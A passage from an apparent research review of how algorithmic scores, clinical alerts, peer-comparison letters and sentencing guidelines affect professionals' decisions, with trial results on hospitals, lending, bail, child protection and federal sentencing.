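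In the late 1990s, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but that result came from an analysis after the fact. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever they are told.

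*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

These findings concern accountability for being right. A supervisor who counts deviations holds people accountable for agreeing with the tool, which the same theory predicts will increase conformity. An agency that plans to count deviations therefore can't take reassurance from these findings.

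### How a score can change the decision rule

A tool can influence a decision without recommending anything. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this in May 2020 with 2,140 laypeople recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. About half worked on bail cases and the rest on applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a statistical estimate of the person's risk but no advice on what to decide.

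A score could alter decisions by changing how risky an applicant seems (the belief in the earlier model) or how much risk people will accept (the threshold). These effects are hard to tell apart, because asking participants to estimate the risk before they decide would itself make them think about risk. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of participants estimate risks and the others make decisions. For each case, they used the average estimate from people who had seen the same information as a proxy for the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk.

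For loans, the score reduced the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. But the refusal rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The lower estimates did not lead to fewer refusals, because participants also became more cautious. When they thought an applicant's risk was 30%, they refused 8.7% of the time without the score and 18.8% of the time with it. In Green and Chen's simulations, better estimates alone would have cut refusals to 14.9%, but the extra caution raised them to 23.2%.

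In the bail cases, the score made people respond more strongly to differences in risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. Detention fell slightly overall, but in the simulations, the change in how participants weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points.

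None of the four channels fully accounts for this. The score improved people's information, but the comparison holds perceived risk constant. Nobody could blame participants for their choices, ignoring the score took no effort, and the screen did not present either option as the default. Green and Chen's explanation is that a risk score draws attention to risk and away from other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or a poor applicant's need for a loan. By analogy, a flag that measures how unusual a decision is could make people care more about making typical decisions. That is a guess, since no participant saw such a flag.

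The method is weaker because the people who estimated the risks were not the ones who made the decisions. Only the estimators earned a bonus for accuracy. If the two groups thought about risk differently, part of the apparent change in caution could be measurement error.

Participants did not seem to notice any change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although they had just given risk more weight. Interviews with users may therefore miss this kind of influence.

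Professionals respond to scores too. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. But the experiment could not show whether the scores changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much risk they were willing to accept.

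### Following advice that fits what people already think

Professionals may also resist a tool that contradicts them. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a similar pattern in a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool for detecting brain bleeds. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

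If these results carry over to deviation flags, many professionals will ignore the flags, including correct ones, and the main problem will be that flags influence decisions too little rather than too much. But people can follow advice they don't trust. A radiologist who thinks an alert is probably wrong may still recommend another scan, because a jury might later ask why there wasn't one.

Whether people accept advice may also depend on whom it concerns. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did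 not find this pattern when they later tested Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, so it is unclear how they would behave at other times.

Selective adherence would make a flag's average effect misleading. Suppose a tool flags loan officers who approve unusual applicants, and the officers reverse their approvals mostly when the applicant belongs to a group they already distrust. The flag could reduce errors overall while leading officers to reverse justified approvals mainly for that group.

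### When the machine comments on a decision already made

The laboratory design closest to a deviation flag has people decide first and then shows them that the machine disagrees, as Almog's image-sorting experiment did. Bernstein's team tested how the order of events affects jurors in a second experiment, published in 2026. A radiologist again missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other the radiologist reviewed it twice. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after the single review and 53% after the double one. If the first review comes before the AI's result, the flag acts as a comment on an opinion the radiologist has already formed.

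The error, the AI's warning and the override were the same in both versions, so the 22-point difference came from how the radiologist had reached the decision. This suggests that an organization could reduce the penalty for overriding a tool by having people record their own view first and look again when the tool disagrees, without hiding the tool's flags or making them more accurate.

The second look that provides this protection takes time, and hospitals buy these tools partly to work faster. In the earlier model, it lowers the blame for a mistaken override but makes overriding more work, so a radiologist with a long queue might find it easier to accept the flag. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a double review would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality. A single vignette can't show whether radiologists who had seen hundreds of false alarms would still take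 the second look seriously.

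## Randomized trials in hospitals, lending and courts

Field trials test a tool on professionals doing their ordinary work, with real patients or borrowers and under the usual time pressure. As in laboratory experiments, researchers assign the tool at random, but they learn only about the outcomes they measure. Many measure how often people comply with flags, which does not show whether a flag prevented a mistake or a good decision.

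### A near-hard stop on two drugs

The clearest evidence of a flag blocking justified decisions comes from two Philadelphia hospitals. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra et al., 2010) reports a test of a warning against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, about 300 of their patients a year received both drugs, sometimes with good reason, as with some HIV patients.

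This was a guideline flag, because the reference pattern was a safety rule rather than colleagues' past decisions. Its timing matched the direct case exactly, since the flag appeared after the clinician made a choice and before the order took effect.

Clinicians in the alert group saw a warning, and the computer refused the order, if they ordered one drug for a patient already on the other or ordered both together. The warning, reproduced in Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011), described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts.

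In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the bleeding risk, which was already the hospital's practice. The researchers also recorded each order that would have set off the alert.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Prescriptions for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Alerts (real or would-be) | 194 | 148 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
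| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 67% to 95.5%), after adjustment for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same person. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed when the trial ended.

The researchers called it a "desired response" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This measures compliance and does not distinguish a clinician who reconsidered and saw the danger from one who still wanted the drug but got called away before phoning the pharmacy. A patient who went three days without a needed drug would also have counted as a success if nobody reordered it in the first ten minutes.

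The alert allowed for urgent need of the antibiotic, but it told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first and mentioned no exception. A breakdown by drug in HealthExec's *AIM Feature* suggests that the warfarin instruction affected most of the disputed orders. Warfarin accounted for 78 of 83 reorders in the alert group and 121 of 128 in the control group.

### What four delayed treatments can prove

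The university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it at first doubted whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for harm. They looked for delays in giving the antibiotic to patients who needed it, and for patients whose warfarin had been stopped by accident.

They found four cases of delayed or missed treatment, all in the alert group. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment when they should have. Two others got warfarin one day and three days late. The board stopped the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months, and the hospitals abandoned the alert.

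The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Penn Medicine said that none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom told HealthExec that the alert had "later caused harm". They seem to disagree about whether going without a needed drug is itself a harm or only a risk of harm. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an accompanying editorial, thought the delay was more dangerous than the drug combination for patients who had to wait for the antibiotic, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

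The four cases show that a near-hard stop can block justified decisions, but only roughly how often. Four of 52 patients is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 19%. Even if the control group had no delays, chance alone would have put all four cases in the alert group about 8% of the time. The evidence that the alert caused the delays therefore depends less on the count than on the reviewers' judgment that it had likely or definitely caused each one.

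The cases also don't show that the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar leave this open, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. By a rough calculation, the alert accounts for about 85 of the 111 orders that clinicians in the alert group dropped, since they would have dropped about 26 at the control group's rate. If four of those 85 orders were justified and the other 81 were not, the alert did net harm only if losing a needed drug was, on average, more than 20 times as bad as receiving a needless combination.

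But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, nearly four alerts each. If the share of patients whose treatment changed because of an alert was the same as the share of orders that changed, about 23 patients were affected, and the break-even ratio falls to just under five. Counting alerts instead of patients would therefore make the tool look about four times as safe.

Strom thought the delays probably happened because clinicians were distracted while prescribing and never phoned the pharmacy. If so, the delays belong to the effort channel, because the clinicians hadn't been persuaded that the patient didn't need the drug. This explanation also exposes a weakness in the threshold model, which predicts that effort matters little when the stakes are high. That prediction depends on people weighing the effort before they choose. Someone who intends to phone but forgets has made no such choice,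 and can fail to carry out an important decision as easily as a trivial one.

Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, when there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Doctors so rarely have a good reason to do this that blocking the order does little harm.

### When the alert only asks for a response

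The same team tested a milder alert on another risky combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts between August 2006 and December 2007. The control group got a commercial alert they could ignore, and the other group got a custom version they had to answer before continuing.

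Having to answer the alert made no detectable difference. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert, but the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, which is consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Because both groups saw an alert, the trial can't show whether alerts in general have any effect.

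This result is what one would expect from the four channels, since both versions carried much the same information and answering a pop-up adds very little effort. The researchers did not assess whether patients needed the drugs that clinicians gave up. But compliance did not differ between the versions, so the custom alert probably led clinicians to drop few justified orders that they would have kept with the passive one.

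### Written reasons and comparison with colleagues

Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested two other kinds of pressure on doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics do not cure. Their 18-month trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the design and a follow-up one year after the trial ended.

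The trial randomly assigned each practice to one or more of three measures, or to none. The first, suggested alternatives, listed non-antibiotic treatments in the electronic record. The second, a reason requirement, prompted the doctor to justify the antibiotic in writing and added the justification to the patient's record. The third was a monthly email comparing each doctor's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

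Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group during the trial, including the control group. It fell significantly further with written justification and with peer comparison, but not with suggested alternatives. A follow-up tracked prescribing after the measures stopped.

| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing when the measure ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
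| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

A year later, only the peer comparison group was still significantly below the control group. The researchers suggested that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from their screens, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. This fits the idea that requiring a reason works mainly by making the deviation awkward at the time. If the prompts had convinced doctors that the antibiotics were useless, the effect should have lasted longer.

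Debra Goff, an infectious disease pharmacist who was not involved, attributed the success of peer comparison to competitiveness and shame. Shame gives doctors no evidence about their patients, so if Goff is right, the emails were a form of conformity pressure. They may still have improved prescribing, because doctors who deviated from the best performers on these diagnoses were nearly always wrong.

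The trial's main outcome counted any antibiotic for the listed diagnoses as inappropriate, so it could not show whether doctors gave up justified prescriptions. As a safety check, the original trial also measured how often patients who went without antibiotics returned within 30 days with possible bacterial infections. The rate was clearly above the control group's only where clinicians had both written justification and peer comparison, and it was still below 2% there. The two pressures together may have deterred some needed prescriptions, but a return visit doesn't prove that the first doctor should have prescribed.

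*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a smaller pilot of the same three measures. The prescribing rate for the clearly inappropriate diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the drop was not significantly linked to any of the measures. All participants had completed a training module beforehand, and prescribing may have been falling anyway. A simple count can therefore mislead, because a clinic that had introduced one of these tools for everybody would have credited it with the whole drop.

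In the pilot, suggested alternatives did reduce prescribing for other respiratory diagnoses and symptoms, a category the researchers had not classed as inappropriate for antibiotics. If any justified prescriptions were lost, they are more likely to be in this category than among colds, so a trial that measures only the clear-cut cases will miss them.

### Letters to doctors who prescribe more than their peers

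Peer comparison is more like a flag based on past decisions than a prescribing rule is, because it compares a doctor's decisions with those of other doctors. One large trial of peer comparison measured patients' health as well as prescribing. In 2015, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, identified 5,055 primary care doctors in about the top 5% of quetiapine prescribers. This antipsychotic is often given to people with dementia to calm agitation, but it can cause weight gain, falls and cognitive decline, and studies have linked antipsychotics to higher mortality in these patients.

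Half the doctors, chosen at random, received three letters saying that they prescribed far more than their peers and that Medicare was reviewing them. The others got letters about an unrelated regulation. Unlike a pop-up, the letters about prescribing arrived after the decisions and concerned a doctor's overall rate rather than any one patient. The mention of a review also made these letters more threatening than an email from a clinic.

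Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, followed these doctors' dementia patients, 84,881 in nursing homes and 261,288 living in the community, to the end of 2018. The letters cut the average supply of quetiapine by 6.7% in nursing homes and 14.8% in the community. The reduction lasted the whole period in the community but was concentrated in the first year and a half in nursing homes. Patients did not switch to other antipsychotics in detectable numbers.

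The researchers found no significant worsening in cognition, agitation, depression, hospital use or deaths. Deaths in the community were 0.1 percentage points per quarter lower in the letter group, but the researchers tested so many outcomes that this could be luck.

These results are reassuring about the average patient, but less so about the few whose treatment changed. In nursing homes, the letters reduced the share of patients receiving any quetiapine in a quarter by only 0.6 percentage points. If all the patients who went without the drug because of the letters had become agitated, agitation would have risen by about 0.6 points. The trial could not rule this out, because the estimated effect on agitation ranged from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.8.

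The evidence is stronger for the community, where the share of patients receiving quetiapine fell by 1.6 points. Emergency visits rose by at most 0.4 points, so no more than about a quarter of the patients who went without the drug could have made an extra visit as a result. But the community records included no measure of agitation, and a family might have looked after a relative distressed by the loss of a justified prescription without ever going to a hospital.

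The original evaluation (Sacarny and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring how many justified deviations were lost, because it separated patients whose diagnosis supported quetiapine from those whose diagnosis did not. Use fell by about 2% among patients whose diagnosis supported the drug and by about 6% among the others. The letters therefore reduced some justified prescribing, but doctors mostly cut back where guidelines supported doing so.

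### How the four kinds of pressure compare

No trial has compared a soft stop, a hard stop, a reason requirement and peer comparison on the same decisions. Meeker's team tested the last two side by side, but Strom's team tested its two alerts on different drugs and against different control groups. The gap between 57% for the near-hard stop and 25% for the painkiller alert therefore can't be attributed to how hard each alert was to dismiss. Comparisons within each trial are sounder. The near-hard stop raised compliance by 44 percentage points compared with a pharmacist's call, while requiring a response to a soft alert had no measurable effect.

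The tools also differ in which deviations they put pressure on. A hard stop imposes its full burden on every flagged order, even the most clearly justified, and the clinician can't save effort on one patient to use it on another. A reason requirement also adds work to every deviation, but a doctor with a good reason can meet it by typing a sentence. It should deter justified deviations mainly when staff are hurried or when the reason is hard to put into words, as soft information often is.

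Peer comparison leaves doctors free to decide each case. A doctor who wants a lower monthly rate can still prescribe for a patient who needs the drug and cut back elsewhere, and one more prescription barely changes the average. In the quetiapine trial, prescribing fell more among patients who had less reason for the drug, as one would expect if doctors used this freedom sensibly. But a doctor whose patients are unusual, such as one who treats many people with schizophrenia, will have a high rate because of justified prescriptions and will have few others to cut.

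### A lending tool that made deviation easier

If pressure to conform deters good deviations, relieving it should improve results. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a trial that moved toward relieving this pressure. Their 428 lenders were companies that sell goods to other businesses on trade credit, which lets the buyers pay later. All of them used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 for the chance of paying on time and recommended a credit limit.

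Many of the lenders' employers restricted deviations from the recommendation. Some allowed none, and others allowed small ones or required a senior manager's approval. Staff also needed the Credit2B report as paperwork for approving a loan. On 30 November 2018, about half the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount. Moving the slider changed the credit report, so the paperwork supported the amount the lender wanted.

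This trial removed pressure instead of adding a flag, and the reference pattern was a model's recommendation. In terms of the threshold model, the slider reduced the effort of deviating and probably some of the blame, while the recommendation gave lenders the same information. The company also sent emails and put up a banner encouraging lenders to use their private knowledge, so part of the effect may come from that encouragement rather than the slider.

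Lenders with the slider increased their deviations by 18% more than the control group. They moved money from the safest customers towards customers with lower scores, without lending more in total. Most of their changes were small cuts, balanced by a smaller number of large increases. This suggests that the old restrictions had mainly suppressed favourable judgments, such as a lender's belief that a customer with a poor score would repay.

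Those judgments were sound on average. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among the slider group's customers than among the control group's, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. The improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra freedom made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that were on social media. Older research on lending to small firms had suggested a broader role for soft information.

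Among customers with many competing lenders, the slider group did worse than the control group on repayment. But its sales orders grew by 68% more overall, and Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took risks to win business. If so, the same loan could be an unjustified deviation if judged on repayment, as the model does, but a justified one if judged on profit, as the company does. The size of the sales increase should be read with some caution because the trial was so short and the figures came partly from customers' own projections.

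Trade credit suits this question well because the lenders mostly chose how much to lend, not whether to lend. Repayment was therefore visible for most customers, and the selective labels problem was smaller than in bail or bank lending. But the system did not record use of the slider, so the researchers inferred it from the amounts lent. They also had no registered plan for splitting customers into groups, although their checks included a machine-learning method for choosing the groups. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

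The extra deviations improved repayment overall, although the results describe whole portfolios and so do not show which deviations were right. For lenders like these, the earlier restrictions had prevented more good decisions than bad ones, at least where the model was poorly informed.

### Helping loan officers choose when to disagree

Freedom to deviate helps only if people use it in the right cases. *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues, examined this with human evaluators who reviewed loan applications alongside an algorithm's recommendation. The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the recommendation, as Lu explains in Arizona State University's article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The article presents the work as evidence for encouraging loan officers to question AI, but the experiment did not vary encouragement.

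Seeing the factors improved evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm without making them much more frequent. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the improvement came from a small set of cases in which its reasons seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators who noticed this were more likely to override the algorithm and more likely to be right. Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

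When the algorithm's reasons were visible in the experiment, the combined decisions included fewer wrongful rejections of good borrowers, without a significant rise in loans to people who later defaulted. The override rate hardly changed, so an agency that looked only at that rate might have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

For a deviation flag, the equivalent would be to show which features of the case make the decision unusual. A doctor who saw that a heparin reminder depended on recent surgery but not on bleeding could recognise the gap at once. Lu's evaluators were responding to a recommendation, so it is still unknown whether people would use the reasons behind a flag equally well. Explanations also help only when the fault is visible in them, and an evaluator would see no fault in reasons that were incomplete but consistent.

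A tool can change decisions before anyone sees its output. Paravisini and Schoar, in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, randomly introduced credit scores at a bank whose small-business lending committees relied on soft information. The scores made the committees more productive, reduced the need for managers to step in, and made lending more profitable. Committee members also worked harder and got more done when they only expected to receive a score later.

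A score can't convey information about the borrower before anyone has seen it. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores give people more reason to use the information they already have. This resembles the laboratory finding that accountability for accuracy reduces automation bias. Committee members who expect a score could instead try to guess it and avoid contradicting it. Higher profits suggest that this isn't the main effect, but the committees may still have turned down some unusual borrowers who would have repaid.

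### Scores in bail hearings and child protection

Courts and public agencies have run very few randomized trials of these tools. The best-known trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether judges received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and comes with a recommendation about release. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported from preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

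Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method for dealing with hidden outcomes, described earlier, to the same trial. They found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to require cash bail. Replacing the judge with the tool would have made those decisions less accurate. Pressure to conform would therefore have been a poor idea in this court, because it would have moved judges' decisions closer to those of the less accurate tool.

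The trial provides little evidence on whether such pressure deters good deviations, because the assessment changed few decisions. A result near zero could also occur if the tool prevented some errors and caused a similar number. The judge got the information before deciding and received no separate signal when a decision departed from it, so a flag that appeared afterwards might have had a different effect.

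Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills found larger effects in child protection. In *Better Together?* (2025), they randomized whether the staff who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate could see an algorithm's risk score. Access to the score reduced later hospital visits for child injuries by about 30%. Notes from staff discussions suggest that seeing the score let them concentrate on other details in the report. The gain did not come from following the score more closely.

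This is encouraging because it shows that a tool can improve decisions without pulling them towards its own predictions. It also shows the danger of measuring success by agreement with a score, since a manager who did so would have missed the improvement. But staff were free to disagree with the score, and the tool didn't flag their disagreements. If a supervisor had asked them to explain each investigation of a low-scoring family, they might have stopped looking for information the score left out.

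### Which trials counted lost justified deviations

The trials fall into a rough order according to how much they can reveal about good decisions that people gave up.

| Trial and date | Main measure | Evidence on lost justified deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Response-required alert, 2006–07 | Compliance | None |
| Credit committee scores | Productivity and profit | Only through total profit |
| Antibiotic prompts and emails, 2016 | Compliance | Return visits for infections |
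| Bail assessment, 2023 | Decisions and misconduct | Net change in errors |
| Child-protection score, 2025 | Investigations and injuries | Net change in harm |
| Quetiapine letters, 2015–18 | Days of the drug | Health of all patients, and use by diagnosis |
| Credit slider, 2018–19 | Late payment | Net gain when lenders could deviate more |
| Algorithm's reasons shown to loan officers | Both kinds of lending error | Wrongful rejections, counted separately |
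| Near-hard stop, 2006–07 | Compliance | Four individual cases |

Trials that measure outcomes can show whether a tool helped on balance, which is often what an agency most needs to know. But a tool can improve outcomes overall while preventing many justified deviations, if it prevents even more mistakes. Only the near-hard-stop trial identified particular patients who did not get a decision they needed. Monthly checks, which an ethics board had insisted on, revealed these cases in a trial that would have counted as a success on its main measure alone.

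The same trial could have measured directly how many good and bad decisions the alert deterred. The researchers logged when the alert would have fired in the control group, so they knew what clinicians in both groups had first wanted to do. Experts could have reviewed those 342 orders without knowing which group each came from, and marked each as justified or not.

Such a trial would need to be much larger. If a tenth of the flagged orders had been justified, the alert group would have had about 19 justified orders and the control group about 15, enough to detect only a very large effect. The rarer justified deviations are, the more decisions researchers must review to learn what happens to them.

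## Natural experiments in sentencing, bail and refereeing

Courts seldom let researchers randomize how judges decide, but legislatures and agencies often change the rules. When a sudden change affects only some cases, or takes effect on a known day, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare the decisions made with and without it. These studies cover thousands of real decisions by people with reputations to protect. But a new law often changes several things at once, so something other than the tool may have altered the decisions.

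None of these studies tests a flag computed from colleagues' past decisions. Sentencing guidelines are the closest comparison, since a judge can see at once that a sentence falls outside the range. The bail and immigration tools make recommendations before the decision. Tennis umpires got no advice, but they knew that a machine might overrule them in front of the crowd.

### Federal guidelines, from binding to advisory

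In 1984, Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines meant to stop federal judges from giving different sentences to similar offenders. More than a hundred district courts struck the law down, according to *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1989. Under the guidelines, a judge calculated a range in months from the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, and needed an approved reason to go outside it.

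The Commission had based the first ranges partly on past sentences, so they were somewhat closer to a record of past decisions than most written rules are. But they also had legal force, and an appeal court could reverse a judge who departed from them without good grounds. A message on a screen puts much less pressure on its reader.

In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory instead of binding. Judges still had to calculate the range and consider it, but they could now sentence outside it based on the broader factors that Congress had listed in a statute, such as the defendant's history.

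Federal lawyers call a sentence of this kind a *variance*. They came to reserve "departure" for a sentence outside the range on grounds that the guidelines listed. Both are departures in the wider sense introduced earlier.

### When Congress asked who was departing

In 2003, two years before *Booker*, Congress tried to make departures rarer through the Feeney Amendment, part of the PROTECT Act, a child-protection law. The amendment limited judges' power to sentence below the range and required appeal courts to review downward departures more strictly. The *President's Column* of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) explained that the final version prohibited downward departures only in child-related and sex offences. It also described the new reporting requirements for judges as burdensome.

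The American Prospect reported that some judges felt the reporting rules recalled blacklisting. The ABA Journal reported that judges from Chief Justice William Rehnquist down saw the law as an attempt to intimidate them. Their objection fits the blame channel. Reporting to Washington that a judge has departed from the guidelines adds no new information about the defendant, so if the report changes the judge's next sentence, it does so by making departures riskier for the judge.

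Freeborn and Hartmann (2009), in *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, measured the amendment's effect using all federal sentences between 1999 and 2004. They controlled for offence type, court district, and the defendant's criminal history and demographics. The amendment reduced the probability of a downward departure by 5% and lengthened prison sentences by about two months. They looked for signs that judges were getting round the law by other means and found none.

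The drop in departures can't fully explain the longer sentences. Even if the 5% meant five in every 100 defendants, each of those five would have had to receive 40 extra months to raise the average by two months. Judges who still departed may have departed by less than before, so a count of departures could understate the pressure. The PROTECT Act also raised some penalties directly, and the study's controls may not have removed all of that effect.

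The study is good evidence of pressure towards the pattern, but it does not show whether the departures that disappeared were justified. The legal standard cannot settle this because the amendment changed it, and the same lenient sentence could be proper in 2002 and improper in 2004. Judging by outcomes would require knowing whether defendants who served longer committed fewer crimes afterwards, and whether that was worth the extra time in prison. Because the amendment targeted lenient sentences, it could not have corrected cases in which a judge was wrongly harsh.

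### Mistakes on Maryland's worksheets

Mistaken recommendations provide a better test because researchers know what the recommendations should have been. In Maryland, where the guidelines are advisory, someone works out the recommended sentence on a paper worksheet and sometimes gets it wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used these errors to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the case. According to Albright's summary of their results, mistakenly high or low recommendations changed judges' sentences, with other case characteristics held constant.

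Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct range for an offender is two to four years, but an addition error on the worksheet produces a range of three to five. A sentence of two and a half years would follow the guidelines but look like a departure. If the judge gives three years instead, the court loses a deviation from the worksheet's range that the guidelines themselves justified. This is the only sentencing study here in which researchers can identify such a loss without debating what the right sentence was.

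The errors can't show why judges followed the worksheet. Some may have trusted the arithmetic and taken the range as accurate guidance on how courts should treat such a case. Others may have thought the range too high but not wanted to explain a sentence below it. Either way, they did not fully correct the mistake, although the facts needed to do so were in the file.

Sentencing guidelines can influence judges even without legal force. In *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019) studied states that introduced either voluntary guidelines or presumptive ones, whose range a judge should follow unless there is a reason not to. They found that both kinds can contribute to shorter sentences, smaller differences between judges and smaller racial disparities.

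These benefits are substantial. When similar offenders get different sentences depending on the judge, some of those sentences must be too harsh or too lenient, so narrowing the gap between judges probably removes many bad deviations. But we can't tell from the size of the gap how many good deviations were also removed. The gap shrinks by the same amount whether a lenient judge gives up a careless sentence or one that took proper account of an unusual defendant.

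### The end of the federal departure step

Federal judges no longer consider departures as a separate step in sentencing. From *Booker* until late 2025, they followed three steps: calculate the range, consider the departure grounds listed in the guidelines, then weigh the statutory factors and decide whether to vary. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) notes that courts had increasingly focused on the third step, which covers a wider range of information about the defendant. Courts were applying departures, including those requested by prosecutors, in only 4% of sentencings, according to the National Law Review.

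On 1 November 2025, the Commission removed the second step and deleted most of the departure provisions. It kept a few in another form, including the one for defendants who help prosecutors. A judge now calculates the advisory range and goes directly to the statutory factors. The Commission's next amendments, adopted in April 2026, mainly concerned other matters. Davis Vanguard's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Adopts Amendments to Simplify Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) lists an inflation adjustment for economic crimes, simpler rules for multiple convictions and the removal of more than two dozen rarely used sentencing factors.

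Judges can still sentence outside the range, and the range still makes those deviations visible. But they no longer have to consider whether an unusual case fits one of the grounds the Commission listed in advance. That could matter for deviations based on soft information, because a list often leaves out the details that make a case unusual. However, judges had already been using variances for this purpose for years, so the amendment probably affected paperwork more than sentences.

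### Adding a recommendation to a known risk score

The Kentucky bail reform added a recommendation to a risk level that most judges already knew. The size of its effect matters whether or not Albright is right that judges wanted to share the blame. Estimating that effect took several steps.

Kentucky's risk assessment was a checklist that gave defendants points, such as seven for being charged with a new offence while another case was pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and one for having no verified means of support. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the level, but Albright could reconstruct the exact scores for about 131,000 cases decided between March 2011 and June 2013. The law recommending bail without a money payment for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants took effect on 8 June 2011.

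This allowed two comparisons. In one, which used high-risk defendants as a control group, the rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31%.

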